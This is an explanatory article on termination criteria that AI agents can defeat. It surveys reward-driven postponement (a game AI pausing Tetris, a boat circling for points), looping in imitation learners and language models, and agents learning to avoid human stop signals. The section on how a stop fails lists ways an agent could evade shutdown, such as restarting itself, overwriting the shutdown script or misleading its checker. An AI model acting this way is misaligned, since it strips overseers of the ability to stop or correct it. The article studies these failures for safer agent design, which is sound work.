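# Termination criteria that an agent's own actions can make impossible to meet

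## What is a termination criterion, and when can it no longer be met?

A termination criterion is a condition that should end an episode, a task, a deployment or a rule once it becomes true. "Stop when the tests pass" contains one, as does "this rule lapses when a replacement is ready". AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own, usually work under at least one such condition. An agent can often influence the fact that should stop it, or the way somebody measures that fact. It can then make the condition permanently impossible to meet, or keep acting in a way that prevents it from coming true. Either way, the condition no longer limits the agent. This can happen because the agent gains by continuing, or by accident, such as when it deletes the wrong file.

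### Episodes and how they end

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes this learning as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One run of the loop from a starting state to an end is an episode, and a state that ends the episode is a terminal state, after which the agent collects no more reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of zero each time, so the process formally runs forever but nothing more happens in it.

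Some tasks are continual, with no terminal state, and could run forever. Others have a fixed length that the agent knows in advance, and the survey calls these finite-horizon problems. In an ordinary episodic task, the length varies, partly because of the agent's actions. The survey's example is a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on what both the chatbot and the user write.

Games have the clearest termination criteria, since they end when somebody wins or loses. Bista's other everyday example is a robot that reaches its goal or falls over. But players can still affect whether a game ends. Two chess players could put off checkmate indefinitely by moving their pieces back and forth, which is why the rules declare a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

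Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that lets a user set a completion condition. VentureBeat gives the example of requiring that all the tests in a certain folder pass and that the lint step, an automatic check for sloppy code, find no problems. After each turn, a small, fast model checks the condition, and the agent starts another turn if the model finds it unmet. Anthropic lists the possible verdicts as "not yet met", "met", and "impossible", so it evidently expected users to set some conditions that can't be met.

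A legislature can also make a law temporary by giving it an end date, after which it lapses unless a new vote extends it, or by tying its end to an event, such as the next election. A date arrives whatever anyone does, but the end of a rule that lasts "until an adequate safeguard is ready" may depend on the work of the people it binds.

### The four steps of a stop

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for oil platforms and chemical plants divide the shutdown system into parts. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists three: input elements, a logic solver and final elements. In one example, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank and sends the reading to the logic solver, which compares it with a threshold set above the ordinary alarm level. If the pressure exceeds the threshold, the logic solver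 sends a command, often by switching a signal off, and a shutdown valve closes.

Counting the pressure itself, there are four steps. The world reaches a certain state, something measures it, something decides that the measurement calls for a stop, and something carries out the stop. Stopping a software agent takes the same steps. Suppose an agent is told to work through a queue of support tickets and stop when the queue is empty. The queue has to empty, a query has to count the open tickets and return zero, a supervising script has to compare that count with zero, and the script has to shut the agent down. The trigger is the event that sets off the stop. Here it is the zero that the script receives; in other cases it may be a test result, a verdict, a date or a button press. The trigger is only evidence that the world meets the criterion, so it can occur when the criterion is unmet or fail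 to occur when it is met.

An agent can get in the way at every step, and it needn't mean to:

- In the world, it can close tickets so carelessly that each one produces complaints and therefore new tickets.
- In the measurement, it can change the format of the ticket database, so that the query returns an error instead of a number.
- In the decision, it can supply misleading evidence. Anthropic's checking model receives the condition and the conversation so far, and the agent wrote much of that conversation.
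- In carrying out the stop, an agent with permission to manage processes can restart itself after a shutdown, or overwrite the script that was going to shut it down.

Plant engineers address this kind of problem by separating the systems. Lundteigen requires that independent safety systems each have their own input elements, logic solver and final elements, and counts two systems that share a shutdown valve as only partly independent. An agent whose supervising script runs on the same machine and under the same user account has none of this separation. Even with separate equipment, a plant's ordinary control system can still change the dedicated transmitter's reading, because its job is to control the pressure that the transmitter measures.

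A causally insulated trigger is one that no action of the agent can influence, whether through the world, the measurement, the clock or the stopping mechanism. An external bound is much more common. This is a limit on steps, time or money that something outside the agent counts and enforces. In reinforcement learning, truncation means cutting an episode off from outside while the learner still counts the value of the state where it stopped, unlike at a terminal state, where there is no further value to count.

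### How a stop fails

From the outside, most failures to stop look the same: the agent is still running. Underneath there are five different situations.

A termination criterion may be impossible to meet from the start. If two tests in a suite contradict each other, no program can pass both, so an agent told to continue until every test passes can never finish, even though its own actions didn't cause the problem.

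An agent may make its own termination criterion impossible to meet. Suppose the criterion is that a test passes, and the test reads a data file. The agent could finish until it deletes the only copy of that file while tidying up. It is then in a dead end, a state from which no available sequence of actions can make the criterion true.

In endless postponement, the agent could still meet the criterion at any time, but never does because it keeps doing other work. For example, it might keep improving code that already works and never fix the last failing test.

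The criterion may be true without anything registering it. Valmari (2015), in *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*, describes an example from concurrent programming. Peterson's algorithm lets several programs, or customers, take turns with a shared resource. A customer waits at a series of gates until no rival is at the same gate or further on, or until a later arrival takes over its place at the back of the line. Valmari modelled the algorithm with the gates numbered from 0 instead of 1, so the value 0 meant both "not interested" and "at the first gate". When one of two customers had quit for good, the other waited forever even though the way was clear, because the variable it read was 0 in either case. The error stayed hidden until Valmari allowed a customer to stop, because customers had always kept coming back, and each new arrival at the gate released whoever was waiting there.

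Finally, the agent may continue even after the stop is registered. When the count reaches zero, the script issues its stop command, but the command may fail or the agent may treat it as just another message to consider.

The five cases need different repairs. A deadline ends a postponement but cannot restore a deleted file, and more working time helps with neither. Fixing the counter helps only when it failed to record a success.

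The opposite failure is empty satisfaction, in which an agent stops when it shouldn't because it has met the criterion in name only. An agent that deletes the failing tests has a suite in which every test passes, and an agent that closes all its tickets unread has an empty queue. The access that allows this often allows a dead end too, since an agent that can edit the tests can break them as well as remove them. A designer who guards against only one of these failures may well run into the other.

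### A formal test

Let V(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the terminal set (the set of all terminal states) from state s. A dead end is a state with V(s) = 0. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) use the same definition in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, but write P\* for V. V stands for value, meaning expected future reward, here for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for terminating and nothing for anything else, with no discount for delay. In a problem with finitely many states, 1 − V(s) is the smallest risk of landing in a dead end that any policy can achieve from s.

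Kolobov and colleagues needed the definition because the standard model of goal-directed planning, the stochastic shortest path problem, assumes that dead ends don't exist. In that model, each action has a cost, and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. The model requires at least one proper policy, meaning one that reaches the goal with probability 1 from any state. All other policies are improper. Their paper is mainly about how to plan when every policy risks reaching a dead end, but they also note that even verifying that there are no dead ends can be hard.

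Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, calls a policy proper if, in a problem with N states, it has a positive chance of reaching the goal within N steps from every starting state. For a finite problem and a policy that doesn't change over time, this is equivalent to reaching the goal with probability 1, though it looks weaker. If ε is the smallest of those chances, the probability of missing the goal through k successive blocks of N steps is at most (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

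The model also assumes that every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one starting state, so an agent that minimises cost will avoid such policies. Francis-Staite points out that this can fail if some loop of actions costs nothing, because an agent can then repeat the loop forever and never reach the goal. The usual fix is to add a small cost to every step. The classical theory's guarantee that agents finish therefore depends partly on the assumption that delay has a cost, and whoever sets up a real agent has to make that true.

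V(s) doesn't show whether an agent is postponing termination, because it describes the best policy and the agent may be following a different one. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) defines a state as a dead end for a particular policy if that policy has no chance of reaching the terminal state from it, and as a dead end without qualification if this holds for every policy. It also defines an attention state, from which at least one policy never reaches the terminal state. An attention state can have V(s) = 1, which means the best policy is certain to finish from there even though another policy never would. If an agent can always do nothing, and the terminal state is never reached unless the agent acts, then every nonterminal state is an attention state.

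Ideally, a whole system can still reach its end from every reachable state. In branching-time logic, a notation for statements about a system's possible futures, this property is written AG EF. AG means "at every point along all paths" and EF means "there is some path on which, eventually". Valmari calls a system with this property AG EF terminating, and software can check for it automatically. *QCTL model-checking with QBF solvers* (2020) uses a formula of the same form for what it calls the reset property, which means that from every reachable state the system can get back to at least one of a small set of states.

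AG EF requires only that the end stays possible, while the stronger property, AF, requires every path to reach it. Peterson's algorithm shows the difference. With two customers, every path leads a waiting customer to the resource. With more, a customer has to check its rivals one by one in a loop, and on some paths it loops forever. Valmari calls the weaker requirement "much better than nothing", which seems fair for customers with no reason to linger. But for an agent that might get more reward by continuing, AG EF doesn't address the main worry, which is that the agent will keep going even though it could stop.

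The choice of terminal set also matters. If the set is "all states in which the queue is empty", then V(s) = 1 is compatible with a broken counter and with a shutdown command that does nothing. To cover those failures, the state description has to include the counter, the script and the stopping mechanism, and the terminal set has to contain only states in which the agent has actually stopped. A state in which nobody can repair the counter is then a dead end. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents often get only a noisy or partial view of the world; in a maze, the same picture of a door may fit many different places. Monitors are limited in the same way, so two states that look identical to a monitor may need different decisions.

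Whether a dead end is permanent also depends on whose actions count. V(s) is a maximum over what the agent can do, so an agent that has lost its login to the ticket system is in a dead end. But an administrator can restore the login, and if the administrator's actions count as available, V(s) goes back up. The claim that a criterion can never be met is therefore incomplete without a list of the people and programs that might intervene. It also matters whether they would notice the problem.

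### The ticket queue

In a simple example, an agent is told to "stop when the ticket queue is empty". The queue starts with 5 tickets, and each ticket the agent closes produces two new ones with probability p, and otherwise none.

Let q be the chance that a single ticket, along with all the tickets that descend from it, is eventually gone. With probability 1 − p the ticket leaves nothing behind. With probability p it leaves two, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

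q = (1 − p) + p·q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = (1 − p)/p, and the true chance is the smaller one. The chance of dying out within n generations starts at zero and rises with n, but it can't exceed the smaller solution. The lines of the five original tickets die out independently, so the chance that the whole queue empties is q⁵.

For p = 0.4, the second solution is 1.5, which is too large to be a probability, so q = 1 and the queue is certain to empty. Each closed ticket creates 0.8 new ones on average, so the agent needs an average of 25 closures to clear the original five tickets and all that follow from them. At exactly p = 0.5, the queue is still certain to empty, but the expected number of closures is infinite.

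For p = 0.6, q is 2/3, and the chance of ever finishing is (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13. In the other 87% of cases, the queue grows without end even though the agent keeps closing tickets. The AG EF property still holds throughout, because the chance of emptying a queue of n open tickets is (2/3)^n, which is small for large n but never zero.

*Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) explains how this is possible. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A decision problem becomes one when the agent fixes a policy that depends only on the current state. The paper calls a chain decisive if, with probability 1, it eventually reaches either the target or a state from which it can't reach the target. Every finite chain is decisive. An infinite chain is decisive if there is some positive number such that, from every state, the chance of reaching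 the target is either zero or at least that number. The queue has infinitely many possible lengths, and at p = 0.6 no such number exists, because (2/3)^n gets arbitrarily close to zero as n grows.

Real ticket systems are finite. If the system discards any ticket that would take the queue past 100, the chain is finite and has no dead ends, so the queue empties with probability 1, even at p = 0.6. But this takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ closures on average. An agent that closed a million tickets a second would need about 170,000 years, so the operator still needs an external bound.

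The agent may also control p. If careful work gives p = 0.4 and hurried work gives p = 0.6, then V(s) = 1 at every queue length, because an agent that always works carefully always meets the termination criterion. That policy is proper, while always hurrying is improper. An auditor who computed only V(s) would get 1 whichever policy the agent followed.

Now go back to p = 0.4 and add a 1% risk, at each attempt to close a ticket, that the agent loses access to the queue for good. The equation becomes

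q = 0.99(0.6 + 0.4q²),

whose smaller solution is q ≈ 0.956, and q⁵ ≈ 0.80. A risk that looks negligible on any one attempt leaves the agent with a one-in-five chance of never finishing, because it typically makes a couple of dozen attempts. The damage grows with the size of the job.

| Tickets at the start | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4, 1% risk of losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
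| 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.40 |

The AG EF property and the probabilities of finishing rank the two faulty queues in opposite orders, so an assessment that used only one of these measures would badly misjudge one of the queues. The queue with the access risk fails the AG EF test because it has a reachable dead end, though from five tickets it finishes four times out of five. The uncapped queue at p = 0.6 passes the test but hardly ever finishes.

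The 0.80 also assumes that nobody steps in. If an operator restores lost access half the time, the chance of finishing from five tickets rises to about 0.89. If the operator always restores it, the chance is 1 again, so losing access is not a dead end for the agent and operator together.

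## Why does reward make a learning agent put off the end of its episode?

Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) describes a program that plays old Nintendo games. In Tetris, blocks fall onto a pile, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top of the screen. The program was terrible at Tetris and never completed a line. Just before the block that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

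The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, where games store values such as the score and the player's position. Murphy recorded a short session of human play, and the program searched the recording for bytes whose values generally went up. It then treated rising values in those bytes as success, and ignored the picture and the sound.

To choose its moves, the program kept 40 candidate futures, which were sequences of button presses up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) long. It built them mostly from ten-frame snippets of the human's play. In each round, it tried the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move in a simulated console, then ran all 40 futures from the resulting position. A move scored well if some of those futures increased the chosen bytes. The program committed to the best move, replaced the worst futures and started again.

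The snippets included pausing because the human had pressed the start button to get through the menus, and the same button pauses the game. With the Tetris pile near the top, every future that kept playing soon reached the end of the game. A paused game loses nothing, and it may even seem to improve slightly. Murphy suggests this happened in Bubble Bobble, where the byte that tracks the position in the music probably kept rising during a pause. There the program paused for about a thousand frames until a promising future turned up by chance, then resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris it never resumed, presumably because nothing could save the game by then.

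Leaving the game paused is endless postponement, since one press of the start button would have let the game end. The program could also stall without pausing. During development, the snippet "press no buttons" sometimes took over all the futures the program was considering, because waiting also made some counters rise, and Murphy had to cap how often the program could use it.

### When waiting pays more than finishing

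Murphy's program planned by search, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning can face the same incentive. Suppose it receives a reward r at every step while the episode lasts, and a single bonus B for finishing. Suppose also that a reward t steps away counts for only γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Never finishing is then worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ),

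and finishing now is worth B. Never finishing is therefore better whenever

r/(1 − γ) > B.

With a reward of r = 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that never finishes earns a discounted total of r/(1 − γ) = 100, so it does better by never finishing if the bonus for finishing is below 100. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is 1,000. A designer who gives 1 point per step for staying on the track and 50 points for crossing the finish line has, probably without noticing, made it more rewarding to avoid the finish line than to cross it.

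The agent can keep putting off the end without planning to go on forever. Waiting one step and then finishing is worth r + γB, which exceeds B exactly when never finishing is also worth more than B. If waiting one more step is better than finishing now, it will be better at the next step too. A time limit eventually ends the delay, but an agent that knows the limit can wait until the last moment and still collect the bonus.

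The per-step reward may come from something that looks harmless. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known boat-racing agent that earned points for collecting items and for winning the race. It circled a small area, collecting the same items again and again, and never finished the race.

Designers sometimes want the agent to put off the end of its episode because ending means it has failed. Simulated walking robots, for example, often receive a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which they haven't fallen over. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot and never took a step. Even at 5, standing still wasn't the best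 possible policy, since a robot that walks without falling collects the bonus too. But early in training, trying to walk usually ends in a fall, and the robot loses more reward by falling when the bonus is larger.

A negative reward per step reverses the inequality. At r = −1 and γ = 0.99, going on forever gives a return of −100, so the agent does better by ending the episode even if it receives a reward of −99 for doing so. This is useful if finishing the task is the only way to end the episode, but if the agent can also end it by driving off a cliff, it may learn to do that.

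### Imitation learners that loop or quit

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, so nobody has to write down a reward. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, a common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

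*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem in an example with three states: 1, 2 and the goal. The expert moves from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. The agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before moving to the goal.

The reward for a move depends on how often the expert and the agent each make it. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's moves, so D = 1/2 and the reward, with base-10 logarithms, is 0.3. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 0.477. The expert never moves back from 2 to 1, so the reward for that move is 0.

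With γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth

direct: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

detour: 0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06.

The agent earns more by going back. In general, the direct route wins only if

r(1→2) < ((1 − γ²)/γ) × r(2→goal).

At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is about 0.02, so the first move would have to earn less than 0.01 for the detour to lower the return, and it earns 0.3. Natural logarithms would multiply both rewards by the same number, which wouldn't change the comparison. Further training of the discriminator doesn't remove the problem. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, both of the expert's moves would earn 0.3, and a detour would still raise the return as long as the backward move carried no penalty.

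*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extended the argument to tasks of any length. It assumed an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and zero for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and receive R, or it can step away for no reward, step back for R, and repeat forever. The loop has a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. Looping yields more than finishing when γ exceeds about 0.618, and almost 50 times as much at the usual value of 0.99.

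Another common reward, log D, is never positive, and it makes agents end episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues saw a similar effect even with log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learned to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

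An agent can do fairly well on an imitation task because of the reward's sign alone, without learning from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent earned a constant positive reward that carried no information. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, for which the episode ends with a fall, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate.

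Both biases come from the convention that the agent earns zero forever after a terminal state. Zero is the worst reward if all the others are positive, and the best if they are all negative. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by using the discriminator to score the state after the end as well. They added steps in that state to both the expert's and the agent's recordings. If the expert finishes the task, the agent now earns a reward for being finished, because that looks like expert behaviour.

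In the three-state example, suppose D = 1/2 in the state after the end, which then gives a reward of 0.3 per step. Finishing is then worth 0.3 × 0.99/0.01, or about 30, plus the reward for the last move, while looping forever at the old rewards is worth only about 15. The repair also worked in simulation, where a robot arm had to reach a block or push it next to another. With the always-positive reward and no repair, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but with the repair it learned quickly.

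Jena and colleagues objected that the repair treats all endings alike. In one of their test tasks, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. If most of the reward comes from being finished, how the agent finishes has little effect on its total. In such tasks, their own version of the repaired method settled on poor policies, as did the always-negative reward. They recommended log D − log(1 − D) and proved that, with an ideal discriminator, the agent gains nothing by looping or quitting early. But the proof doesn't cover the start of training, when the same formula can encourage quitting, as Kostrikov and colleagues had found.

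*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the three-state example into a pair of quick tests. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or leave early for a terminal state. Each step gives a reward of +1 in the first test, EarlyTerm+, and −1 in the second, EarlyTerm−. An algorithm biased towards long episodes will pass the first test and fail the second, and one biased towards short episodes will do the opposite, so an algorithm has to pass both.

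In tests, two of three public implementations of the same adversarial imitation algorithm matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third had the reverse results. The algorithm's name is evidently not enough to determine whether an implementation favors longer or shorter episodes.

### Language models and the end token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answer ends when it emits a special end token, so the model's own action ends the answer. In current reinforcement learning on language models, according to Yang and colleagues, an episode ends at this token or at an externally set maximum length. The model usually receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer, and the discount factor is nearly always 1.

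In the inequality, r is zero, so an agent that never finishes gets no reward, and any positive final reward is better. But with γ = 1, the agent gets the same reward for a correct answer after 10,000 tokens as after 100, so if extra reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, it gets more reward on average by answering later.

Developers therefore often penalize length. One method Yang and colleagues describe gives no reward to answers above a length limit, and lowers the limit as training goes on. Other methods subtract a penalty that grows the further an answer exceeds the limit. A discount factor below 1 would also penalize length, though hardly anyone has tried it. At 0.999 per token, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would earn only about 37% of the full reward.

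### Text that cannot end

A language model can also fail to stop when no reward favours delay. The cause may be the decoding rule, which picks each token from the model's probabilities. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) studies this in models trained only to predict text.

This kind of language model gives every token, including the end token, some probability at every step. If the end token's probability never drops below some fixed positive level, the text ends with probability 1, for the same reason that a proper policy is certain to reach its goal. This condition holds when the network's internal values stay within bounds.

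But the argument depends on software sampling from all the tokens, which common decoding rules don't do. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling considers only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, also called top-p, considers only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely ones. Any of these rules can exclude the end token at every step.

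Welleck and colleagues proved this by constructing a network that always ranks the end token last. Its text ends with probability 1 under full sampling, but never ends if the decoding rule drops even the single least likely token. The model and the decoding rule together form the agent's policy, so when the rule drops that token, every state is a dead end for the policy, although a different decoding rule would let the text end.

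The proof only shows that such a network exists, but the paper also measures real ones. After further training on Wikipedia text, GPT-2, a 2019 model, failed to end 37.91% of its continuations within 500 tokens under greedy decoding. Two kinds of smaller network, also with greedy decoding, failed to end about 12% and 1.5% of theirs within 1,500 tokens. With full sampling, both ended all of their continuations within that limit.

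One fix is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. Another is to build the model so that the end token's probability can only rise as the text grows. The second reduced GPT-2's failures to terminate to zero but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

Ordinary chat models later came to repeat themselves much less, but the problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of roughly 30 words at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%. Another small model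 looped in 30%, but the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in only 4%.

A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier one 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it spreads the 70% evenly over them, giving each 14%. Restating still has 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time. A small network trained on an artificial path-finding task similarly moved back and forth between the first two points of the path. It found the goal in about 5% of cases, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

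Reward seems to play little part in making an agent put off the end of its episode. Pipis and colleagues compared two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, one of which had some extra reinforcement learning, and found that the two models looped about equally often. They compared only one such pair, and the extra training was light, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of reward elsewhere.

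Many developers recommend running reasoning models at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. This greatly reduces looping but doesn't correct what the model learned. In a variant of the path-finding task, the network at temperature 1 still took 2.74 times as many steps as a perfect learner.

Once a loop has begun, it tends to get harder to leave, because each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to another. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when leaving becomes impossible. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, once the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only token the model can sample. If this remains true at every token of the repeated passage, the loop is permanent.

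Tests on eleven open models used passages repeated up to 200 times. Depending on the test, 71% to 100% of the passages had locked in this way by the last ten repetitions. With full sampling none had, though the chance of escape can be so small that the output reaches the length limit first.

The usual remedy for a repetition loop is a penalty that makes repeated tokens less likely. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the confidence at which the model gets stuck, for example from 0.9 to 0.985. To guarantee that the model leaves the loop, the penalty has to keep growing until words it hasn't used yet become more likely than the repeated ones.

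DRY, a penalty that many people use when they run models on their own computers, grows exponentially with the length of the repeated text, but to protect formatting it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. These marks are so frequent in lists and structured data that the penalty stays small. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that grows with the number of repetitions rather than their length. Across 1,800 generations of structured text, this cut loops from 167 to 34, and the number that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero.

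DRY's penalty also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. With the new penalty alone, the models kept their normal accuracy, but one of the 1,800 generations still ran until the length limit cut it off.

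## What does an agent learn when a person's stop signal ends the episode?

A person supervising a robot in training often holds an emergency stop button to press when the robot behaves unacceptably. Researchers can use the button presses as training data, so that the robot learns to avoid whatever led to them. An episode can then end either when the robot finishes its task or when the supervisor stops it. A robot that learns only to avoid being stopped may never finish the task.

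In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used a person's takeovers to train a small robot to drive along sidewalks. The person followed with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The data covered 17.4 km of sidewalk and 1,926 takeovers. A network trained on this data predicted which steering choices would lead to another takeover, and the robot picked those least likely to. Nobody told the robot its task, on the premise that a robot that avoids takeovers must be doing it. The premise was reasonable here because the robot controlled only its heading, so it apparently couldn't avoid takeovers by standing still.

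An earlier method added the stop to the ordinary task reward, so the agent still had a reason to finish the task. In the version described in *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019), a stop ends the episode with no further reward. This is the harshest outcome available because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The stop is mainly meant to save time by keeping the agent from exploring places that an expert would never visit, and in some tests the agent learned about ten times faster.

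In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced the task reward with a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. They argue that people can often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the timing shows that the car should have avoided that situation, even though the braking doesn't demonstrate good driving. With a human operator intervening, a real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts.

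The method relies on supervisors intervening at the right times. In simulation, Luo and colleagues usually had the supervisor step in when the expert's action was better than the robot's by more than a set margin. With this rule, the robot scored 78 on average on a task of turning a pen in a robotic hand, where 100 is the level of a good reference policy. The robot scored 35 when the supervisor intervened at random times.

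### The lander that stays off the ground

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested the method on a simulated lunar lander that has to touch down on a landing pad. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. The lander could avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF taught it to stay away. This is endless postponement, since the lander could still have landed.

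RLIF does not reward landing more than staying in the air, because a policy that lands gently and a policy that never comes down both get a total reward of zero, the highest possible.

The general result concerns how often a policy visits each combination of a state s and an action a. Let d(s,a) be the share of its time that the policy spends on that combination, with later visits counting for less. Let φ(s,a) be the probability that the supervisor stops the agent there. The policies that best avoid stops are those that minimize

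I(d) = Σ d(s,a) · φ(s,a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

If the agent can also choose its actions at random, the achievable values of d form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. I(d) is linear, so it is smallest either at a single corner or along a whole edge or side. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of minimizing points the minimal-intervention face. The supervisor stops all the policies on this face equally rarely, so the stops give the agent no reason to choose one over another.

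The size of the face depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from what the best policy would do, the face contains only the best policy. If the supervisor stops just one action in one state, the face contains many policies, most of them useless. The paper measures the face's size by the largest gap in true task reward between any two policies on it. Any policy on the face is good enough when this gap is small, but when it is large the learner needs some other way to choose, and no fixed choice is best for every possible task.

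RLIF's underlying learning algorithm breaks ties between policies by slightly favouring those that vary their actions, but varying actions doesn't bring a lander down.

### Using an earlier policy to break the tie

Pronovost and colleagues propose a solution called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which starts from a prior policy. This policy has usually learned by copying demonstrations, so it can roughly do the task but makes mistakes. RIFT subtracts 1 from the reward for each stop, plus a small penalty for acting differently from the prior policy. Among the policies that avoid stops, it therefore favours those that act most like the prior. If the prior policy tries to land, the new one will too, but more carefully.

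In the main tests, the supervisor stopped the lander whenever its action was worse than the best action by more than a set margin. The table shows how often it landed successfully after training, with no supervisor present.

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
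| Wrongly stops 99% of good episodes | 59% | 61% |

A wrong stop weakens the signal, as a missed stop does, but it also ends the episode early, so the learner gets less experience of what comes later. This is why RIFT's advantage nearly disappears in the last row.

Much of RIFT's success comes from the prior policy. In one test by Pronovost and colleagues, a prior that had learned only from the stops landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. When the supervisor's rule covered only horizontal motion, some of RIFT's landers crashed into the ground, which the rule didn't forbid. But RIFT can also go beyond its prior. When the supervisor objected even to the expert's normal descent speeds, the lander learned to come down more slowly, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed.

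All these supervisors were simulated, and real people behave differently. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and were influenced much less by the quality of its latest action. Such a supervisor might well stop a lander that only hovered, so the agent could no longer avoid stops by hovering.

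Even so, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time when four people supervised it on two simulated tasks. One likely reason is that a stall develops over many steps, while RLIF penalizes only the last one. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots that learn by copying a person's corrections. If the person takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on course. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the intervention, with the largest share on the last step. It also penalizes only the first few interventions in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward.

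### When a stop counts as a terminal state

An emergency stop ends the episode, so the state where it happens can be treated as terminal. Pronovost and colleagues tried this on the lander with the penalty for stops set to zero. Because stops then carried no reward or penalty, training should have left the prior policy unchanged. Instead, the policy learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

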